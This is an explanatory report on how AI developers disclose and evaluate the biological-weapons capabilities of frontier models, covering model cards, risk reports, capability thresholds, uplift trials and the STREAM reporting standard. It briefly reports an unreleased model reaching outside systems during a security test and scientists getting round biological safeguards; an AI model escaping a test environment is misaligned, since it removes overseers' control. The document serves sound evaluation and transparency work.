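# Model cards and shared evaluation sandboxes for disclosing the biological capabilities of AI models

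## Model reports, biological evaluations and the people who use them

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a *model report*, which some companies call a model card and others a system card. The report describes what the model can do, where it fails and what precautions the developer took. For the most capable general-purpose models, it often includes a section on biology, which describes how well the model performs on tasks relevant to making biological weapons and what the developer concluded from the results.

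Anyone who relies on that section has to ask what the developer has disclosed, whether someone outside the company can check it, and what the developer should withhold, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability might help someone use it. Withholding details makes the disclosure less complete and harder to check. The need for outside checks has led to proposals for shared evaluation sandboxes, which are controlled computing environments where more than one organisation can test a model under agreed rules.

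### From the model card to the risk report

The model card originated in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which suggested that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every machine-learning model they release. Most of the nine authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They were concerned with software that works well on average but badly for some people, not with weapons. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with collaborators showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors came to light only after companies had put the systems into use.

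The template has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for two small models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They did not want companies to have to reveal proprietary training techniques, so the original template allowed some secrecy.

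Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them, and by then Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offered a web tool for writing them. But the template suits general-purpose models less well. A smile detector has one job, and readers want to know how well it does it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has no fixed list of uses, and nobody set out to sell some of the abilities that matter most for safety. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard way of reporting evaluations, notes that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

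Each developer built that structure in its own way, and the documents grew longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, keeps a list of public sources on biological evaluations, which it describes as incomplete. The earliest model report on the list is OpenAI's for GPT-4, from 2023. By June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to an archive page, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Developers also revise the documents after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month, including a correction to health-benchmark scores after a misconfigured test.

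Anthropic now reports on its models in both system cards and risk reports. In February Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, which added the risk report. A system card comes out with a model, while a risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's publicly deployed models, along with some that only its own staff use. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the risk report must describe the threats the company considered, the evidence on capabilities, the precautions in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, privacy or public safety, among other reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic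 refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for part of the reasoning.

### Why developers test biology

Language models learn biology from the scientific papers and books in their training data. That knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the skills that speed up research, such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help a person with minimal expertise recreate a known threat. Limited access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though OpenAI does not consider it absolute.

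Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology from other dual-use knowledge. An infection can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Laboratory materials and equipment have also become cheaper and easier to get, so more of the remaining obstacle is know-how, which a language model supplies. Other companies evidently agree, since every safety framework that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

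People disagree about how large the danger is. Anthropic considers it a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff debate the magnitude. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, adds that an AI-generated biological design may not work, and that somebody has to make and test it to find out. Honest and suspicious use can also look alike. According to the same briefing, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got round biological safeguards on its models, but the company did not assert that they intended harm.

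### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs specified tasks. Developers often run it on a version without the usual refusals and filters, to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. A safeguard evaluation tests the refusals and filters themselves. The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological evaluations by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It counts agentic tests as benchmarks, but they differ enough from a list of questions to warrant a separate category.

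A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, so that scores can be compared across models. One might consist of 200 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate genetics. A score means little by itself, so developers compare it with the scores of human experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI compared this with a reference score of 31%, roughly what a specialist at the 80th percentile scored.

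In **expert red-teaming**, specialists question a model in open conversation and change their approach as they go, often posing as someone who wants to misuse it. In a harmless example, a cell biologist might ask for help planning a classroom experiment, press the model wherever its advice is vague, and write up how far a student could have relied on it. This can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend heavily on who was asking.

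An **agentic task** gives the model tools, such as a programming environment, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. For example, the model might have to clean and analyse a public data set on plant growth and produce a correct chart without human help. The evaluator marks the finished work, so the test measures planning and persistence, which a quiz would not.

An **uplift study** measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers assign volunteers, usually at random, to a group with the model or a group without it, give both groups the same task, and treat the difference in results as the uplift. For example, two groups of students might attempt a routine school laboratory exercise, one with an AI model to consult and the other with only a search engine.

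Anthropic has run uplift studies both on paper and in the laboratory, with different results. In the written trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons scenario, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher, and made substantially fewer critical mistakes, than those who had only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory trial showed no uplift, but it was unlikely to detect anything except a very large effect, because only eight people took part, the protocols were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including the group without Claude.

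Developers choose which of these tests to use, and when, largely by the time and resources each requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that automated tests are fairly quick but give a partial picture, while red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and yield evidence closer to real conditions. A developer can therefore begin by comparing a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer may stop there. If it is stronger, the developer next tests whether it removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the developer may simulate a large part of the threat with human participants. In practice these steps often overlap.

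### Capability thresholds

Test results affect decisions through capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability that a company defines in advance in a published safety framework and ties to stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's policy each contain two thresholds for biology and chemistry. In both, the lower threshold concerns people with modest training and known kinds of weapons, and the upper one mainly concerns new weapons. Anthropic abbreviates its two thresholds as CB-1 and CB-2.

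| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company plans in response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tighter security, plus safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process for a threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
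| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons of catastrophic potential | Automatic filters on what goes in and comes out, exemptions for trusted users, constant testing of the filters, and security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations for governments |

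OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a simpler version of the company's distinction between High and Critical models. A High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could introduce new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

The upper thresholds have different consequences. OpenAI commits to stopping until it knows what would make the model safe. Anthropic's own plan does not require a halt at CB-2. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little from the model, but it declines to promise that it will meet that standard whatever its competitors do.

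Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement because no single score is decisive. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's markers on three of the four tests for High, two of which may have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and on none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4. It switched on the stronger protections because the test results no longer let it confidently rule out the ability in question, although it had not established that the model was dangerous.

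Anthropic's harder decision is now whether a model reaches the upper threshold, CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company released the model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

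In cybersecurity, a model did cross an upper threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier training run in August 2026 and began work on another version of its framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, so the Critical rating changed the terms of release but did not prevent it.

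### Who reads a model report

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to serve a broad public, from engineers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. Reports on biological risk have a narrower set of readers, who want different things.

The developer runs many of the tests, writes the report and decides whether to release the model. It wants the report to justify that decision and to satisfy the law and the developer's own framework, without revealing trade secrets or anything that would help an attacker.

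Government institutes test some models before release under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic has worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute on such tests, and values what governments know about the plans of hostile groups. An institute needs enough detail about a company's tests to compare them with its own. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio need access above all. OpenAI gave SecureBio early versions of Astra, including one without the usual biological refusals, and turned off its production filters for the capability tests. Evaluators also have an interest in how the developer words their findings, because many readers will see only the summary in the developer's report.

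A regulator looks for evidence that a company has met a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for technical documentation that officials can review. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 with such obligations in mind. Congress has passed no comparably broad law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

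Everyone else, including academic researchers, journalists and biosecurity specialists, has only the published text. Anthropic has set a useful standard for whether that text is enough. It considers a risk report significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Some outside readers try to make that assessment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the web forum LessWrong, works through one of Anthropic's system cards, including its finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. To judge such a finding, a reader has to know how the company ran its tests, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance and what result would have changed its conclusion. A public document also reaches people looking for a model that would help them do harm, and some of the details that let a researcher check a result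 could be useful to them too.

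## What a biological evaluation result can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's virology questions shows how well one model did on one test. Readers may also infer from it that Astra has the practical ability behind the questions, that people with Astra would do better laboratory work than people without it, or that a biological attack has become more likely. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the score. Model reports tend not to separate them from the score, so readers can mistake a test result for a statement about danger.

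In August 2026, a new working group published distinctions between capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biosecurity, convenes the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and SecureBio gives technical advice. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes capability evaluations as evidence about a model, safeguard evaluations as evidence about its controls, and uplift studies as evidence about the people who use it. None of the three directly measures biological risk, and a model that does well in a safeguard evaluation may still have dangerous knowledge.

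The group's participants come from organisations that test models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They attend by invitation, NTI does not publish their names, and they may not attribute remarks to one another. They may discuss only lawfully public information and may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards or laboratory protocols. The group will not test or certify individual models. These rules make it easier for evaluators from rival countries to talk, but they prevent the group from settling an argument about a test whose details a company has kept private.

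The group's main practical product will be a reporting template, with common fields for an evaluation's purpose, the system tested, the procedure, the results, the assumptions, the uncertainty, the limitations and the decision that the evaluation should inform. An existing checklist, the STREAM criteria, covers similar topics. The group also plans an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to the same decision. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or used different thresholds.

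### From a score to a risk

An argument that runs from a test score to a higher risk needs at least four premises:

1. The task is valid, meaning that success at it requires the ability of concern.
2. The evaluator obtained the model's best performance, or something close to it.
3. Someone has specified a threat model: a type of attacker, the setting in which that person uses the model, and a path from there to harm.
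4. The ability removes or weakens a bottleneck on that path, or makes the resulting harm more severe.

A task can be invalid because its questions leaked into the model's training data, in which case the model may remember the answers. It can also be too artificial. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, criticise a popular benchmark that asks models to spot errors inserted into published protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version. They put more trust in SecureBio's virology test, which asks about practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Specialists averaged 22.1% on it in their own sub-fields.

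A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, even if elicitation was poor. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have written weak prompts, withheld useful tools or allowed too little computation. Even one setting can matter. NTI gives the example of a model run at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a choice that evaluators do not always report. Refusals can also lower a score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted a refusal as zero on one set of tasks, so those scores do not distinguish refusal from inability.

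A low score rules out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluator elicited the model well. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and uses a test that never flags a model without it. If the test would detect nine out of ten capable models, a low score reduces the probability to about 9%. If weak prompting means it would detect only five out of ten, a low score reduces the probability only to about 33%. Outside readers have disputed Anthropic's elicitation of Claude Mythos 5.1 for this reason.

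The threat model matters because the same ability helps some people more than others. An expert can ask a model a precise question and notice when the answer is wrong, while a novice may be able to do neither. A benchmark that experts wrote in technical language may therefore reflect how much a model helps experts better than how much it helps novices. Most companies' lower thresholds concern novices. The argument fails if the test fits no plausible attacker, or fits a different attacker from the one in the conclusion.

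Even a real capability that an attacker can use may barely change the risk if the attacker still lacks something else. NTI's examples are access to materials, hands-on expertise and laboratory capacity. Where one of these is the limiting factor, higher scores on a knowledge benchmark are weak evidence of higher risk. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failures or use scientific tools is stronger, provided that the ability lets the attacker complete a step they previously could not.

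### Claude Opus 4 and the difference between ruling in and ruling out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2. The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed.

In Anthropic's written planning trial, each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the system card, the group with only the internet scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points either way. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group, and the Sonnet 4 group's was 1.70 times. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists an uplift trial for Anthropic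 and none for the other six.

Anthropic had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable, so Opus 4 was within the limit. But the company judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the capability. That was reasonable with groups this small, since the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares published trials and lists only descriptive ratios for this one, without a formal statistical test.

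Other results were less worrying. According to the system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, expert red-teamers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process, but both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 performed much like an earlier Claude model.

When Anthropic announced its decision to apply stronger protections to Opus 4, it explained that its policy required them if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic lacked good evidence either that Opus 4 gave significant help to people with basic technical training or that it did not, and the policy assigned such cases to the stricter level. The decision is therefore not proof that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, and the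 absence of such proof does not make the protections unjustified.

Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they did not think the existing tests could rule it out. They were less satisfied with the reporting. Anthropic had defined a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, which would require a score of 125% from a baseline of 25%. Anthropic had published neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold was attainable.

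Anthropic has since moved closer to ruling in the lower threshold, CB-1. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (known weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (new ones). Treating the model as capable is a decision about how to act and does not demonstrate the capability. Anthropic now has to rule out CB-2 instead, for which tests are harder to design. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 policy relies less on such yes-or-no findings and more on an overall assessment of risk, which involves judgement because Mythos Preview saturates many of the tests.

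### When benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks were saturated by June 2025. They reviewed the model reports of eight developers and found biorisk evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The amount of testing varied widely among the first four. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

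Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were also the only tests whose results an outsider could readily interpret, because companies described most of the others too briefly. But models had gone from mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023 to clearly exceeding them on most public benchmarks. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, only SecureBio's virology test still left models much room to score higher.

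Saturation matters because low benchmark scores were more informative than high ones. A model that does badly on questions experts can answer probably adds little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, but a high score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out so much of real laboratory work. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial argues that companies could once use scores below expert level to help rule out risks but can no longer rely on benchmarks alone.

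Since the review, even the virology test has come to offer little reassurance. Astra's score of 55.78% is about two and a half times the specialists' average, though the test can still rank stronger models. Experts have not stayed ahead for long on newer tests either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that every AI agent tested on a recent set of agentic biology tasks beat the median human expert. More significantly, researchers have now published trials with enough participants to compare benchmark scores with what people manage to do.

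### Trials with human participants

Four trials show how much the result depends on the task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, at the non-profit Active Site (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

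| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people with no laboratory experience | ChatGPT o1 and the internet, against the internet alone; laboratory work | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 | Too small for a statistical conclusion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models, against the internet alone; computer tasks | Accuracy of just over 17%, against about 5%; odds ratio 4.16 | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
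| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several models and the internet, against the internet alone; laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6%; risk ratio 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Reflection | Two groups of 10 novices | Beam, against Kimi K3; written plans | 9 of 10 scored zero with Beam, 8 of 10 with Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

The computer-based trial found the clearest benefit, with novices about three and a half times as accurate when they used models. Zhang and colleagues describe them as "4.16× more accurate", and later reviews repeat the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of success divided by its chance of failure. The trial also mixed two designs. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without models, while the other ten, who did the written and multiple-choice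 questions, alternated between the two conditions.

The same trial shows how far a model's capability can differ from the uplift it gives. On one molecular biology benchmark, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253, so the novices did not use much of the help available. But on a general set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model working alone scored 0.211. Models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given participants the key published paper. The researchers suspect that this removed the need for a model's help in finding it.

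Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. Their participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so, as did five of the 76 without.

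This was a weak null result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The evidence fits a modest benefit better than a dramatic one, but it does not exclude a doubling.

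Choosing how difficult to make the task is a general problem for these trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is no room for improvement. Their own task was too easy by that standard, and staff helped people who got stuck. Their paper also gives inconsistent totals for the second attempt, so only the results of the first are usable. Active Site's tasks met the recommendation, but the trial lost statistical power as a result. Reflection's task was harder still, and the median score was zero in both groups, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference between the models. Because it compared two models with each other, it also could not have shown how much either one helps beyond access to the internet.

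Results also go out of date. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies run for each release. A trial may still mislead in either direction. A fully equipped laboratory spares participants an obstacle that a real attacker would face, but an eight-week limit gives them less time than a determined attacker might have.

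### How much protection does inexperience give?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the best-known sceptical review, makes two arguments. The first is that the studies then available did not show that language models helped people plan an attack. Neither an experiment by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants nor one by OpenAI with 100 found a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. The second argument is that information comes early in the chain of events an attack requires, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how AI affects the whole chain before policymakers act on tests of knowledge.

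Later evidence has weakened the empirical argument. Anthropic's planning trial and the computer-based trial both used stronger models and found large gains. The argument about the chain has held up better, and Active Site's null result is its best support so far. Models that outscored virologists on written tests did not help many beginners finish the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do a task conveys things that text does not.

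Sceptics often call this missing ingredient tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks alone, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Those graduates had teachers, however, so the figure shows that many people can learn the skills but is weaker evidence of how many could do so alone.

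Active Site's data partly support each side. On one core task, 55% of the people without AI succeeded. The researchers had expected far fewer because they thought the skill depended on tacit knowledge. But almost nobody completed all three tasks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, offers a further explanation for the failures. It draws on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and focuses on a choice that participants had to make at a computer before some of the hands-on work. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an option that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, instead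 of 21%.

The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial weaker evidence about current models. It does not show that current models would produce a large uplift, because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work, and only a new trial with novices can test that. Both sides have a stake in the question. Peppin works for Cohere, which develops language models, and SecureBio builds tests of biological risk.

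Even if a future trial found a large uplift, someone would still have to estimate what it meant for the risk of harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to try this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing Active Site's results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The same people put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3%, and those who answered again after seeing the results lowered it to 0.2%.

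The researchers also asked respondents to estimate the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because respondents expected other obstacles to remain. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and in the first survey the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

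## What a complete report would contain

Ho and Berg could not tell whether Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 was attainable because the company had not published its grading rubric. Model reports often leave out details of this kind. The STREAM standard (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what developers should disclose about benchmarks on chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. Several of them work at METR, SecureBio or GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They built on an earlier checklist by one of them and revised their draft after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil-society groups.

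Medicine has a counterpart in the CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers should report about a clinical trial. McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies that misled the public with selective evidence, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues want strong reporting norms in place before anything similar happens in AI.

### The six categories

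The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should disclose | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability tested and the kind of attacker in mind; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer | Whether the test bears on a plausible threat |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and how people or an AI model graded the answers | Whether the score is reliable and comparable with others |
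| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be due to chance or selective reporting |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what to compare the score with instead | Whether the score is high or low |
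| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

The first 23 criteria apply separately to each benchmark, while the five on interpretation apply once to the whole report. No benchmark has to meet all 23, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers and three only when an AI model does, so neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Another three apply if the developer has a human baseline (a reference score from people), and a different two apply if it does not. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has 15 criteria to meet.

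The criteria on threat relevance require a developer to commit to an interpretation of its scores. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a developer that registers a threshold of 60%, the average for novices with a science education, before testing a model on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it and would call for further tests. Without a stated threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the developer considered a score of 55% reassuring.

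The same answer can earn different marks depending on how it is graded. Experts disagree about long answers, AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family, and a rigid answer key may penalise a correct answer in unexpected units. Developers therefore have to report how well human graders agreed, or whether they checked an automatic grader against another grader.

The elicitation criteria cover prompts, tools, and the version of the model tested. The version matters because the training that removes refusals can also make a model less capable. In an earlier OpenAI report, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical or biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

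Average and best scores will probably be the most useful results in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, while the best score may matter more if a single good answer could help an attacker. Human scores provide a fixed point of comparison if the participants had enough time and a reason to try. Otherwise, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can make it look less dangerous than it is, because each model may look only slightly stronger than the last while the absolute level becomes worrying.

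The last category is how the developer reasoned from the results to a decision. The developer has to state what evidence would have led it to a higher risk rating, and whether it registered this before testing, because registering it makes the threshold harder to move afterwards. It must also disclose how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, since a few hours or days would suggest a rushed review.

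### Partial credit and withheld details

For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for providing everything in the minimum requirement, and a full point if it also provides all or most of the additional details. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum includes how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the developer must also report how it motivated participants and how long they spent on a typical question, but it gets no points if it reports only these two details.

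McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion, but they give partial credit to recognise developers that disclose something useful.

Developers may withhold sensitive details without losing credit if the report confirms that they shared those details with an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party. They may also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Relying on a third party's statement protects dangerous information, but the public then has to trust that party's judgement. In a related industry proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out preliminary reporting tiers for biological evaluations.

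Only information in the model report itself counts, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's paper reports human scores and the developer does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule fits poorly with Anthropic's current practice of dividing its reasoning between system cards and risk reports. Applied strictly, a system card would get no credit for an argument that appears only in the risk report.

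STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could choose poor questions, draw the wrong conclusion from the answers and still earn full marks by describing everything clearly. A high grade means outsiders have the information they need to find such faults. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

### What three reports disclosed in 2025

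In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available. The reports predated STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

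For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently and wrote down their reasons, but the Gemini report had only one initial grader. All three then discussed the grades, settled a few disagreements by majority vote and invited the companies to object before finalising the results. They left out red-teaming and uplift studies, which STREAM does not cover. Reed and colleagues published each grade and the reasons for it in a spreadsheet, so others can check their judgements.

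The counts they highlight include criteria that a report met only in part:

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of biology research benchmarks (the report's best result) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
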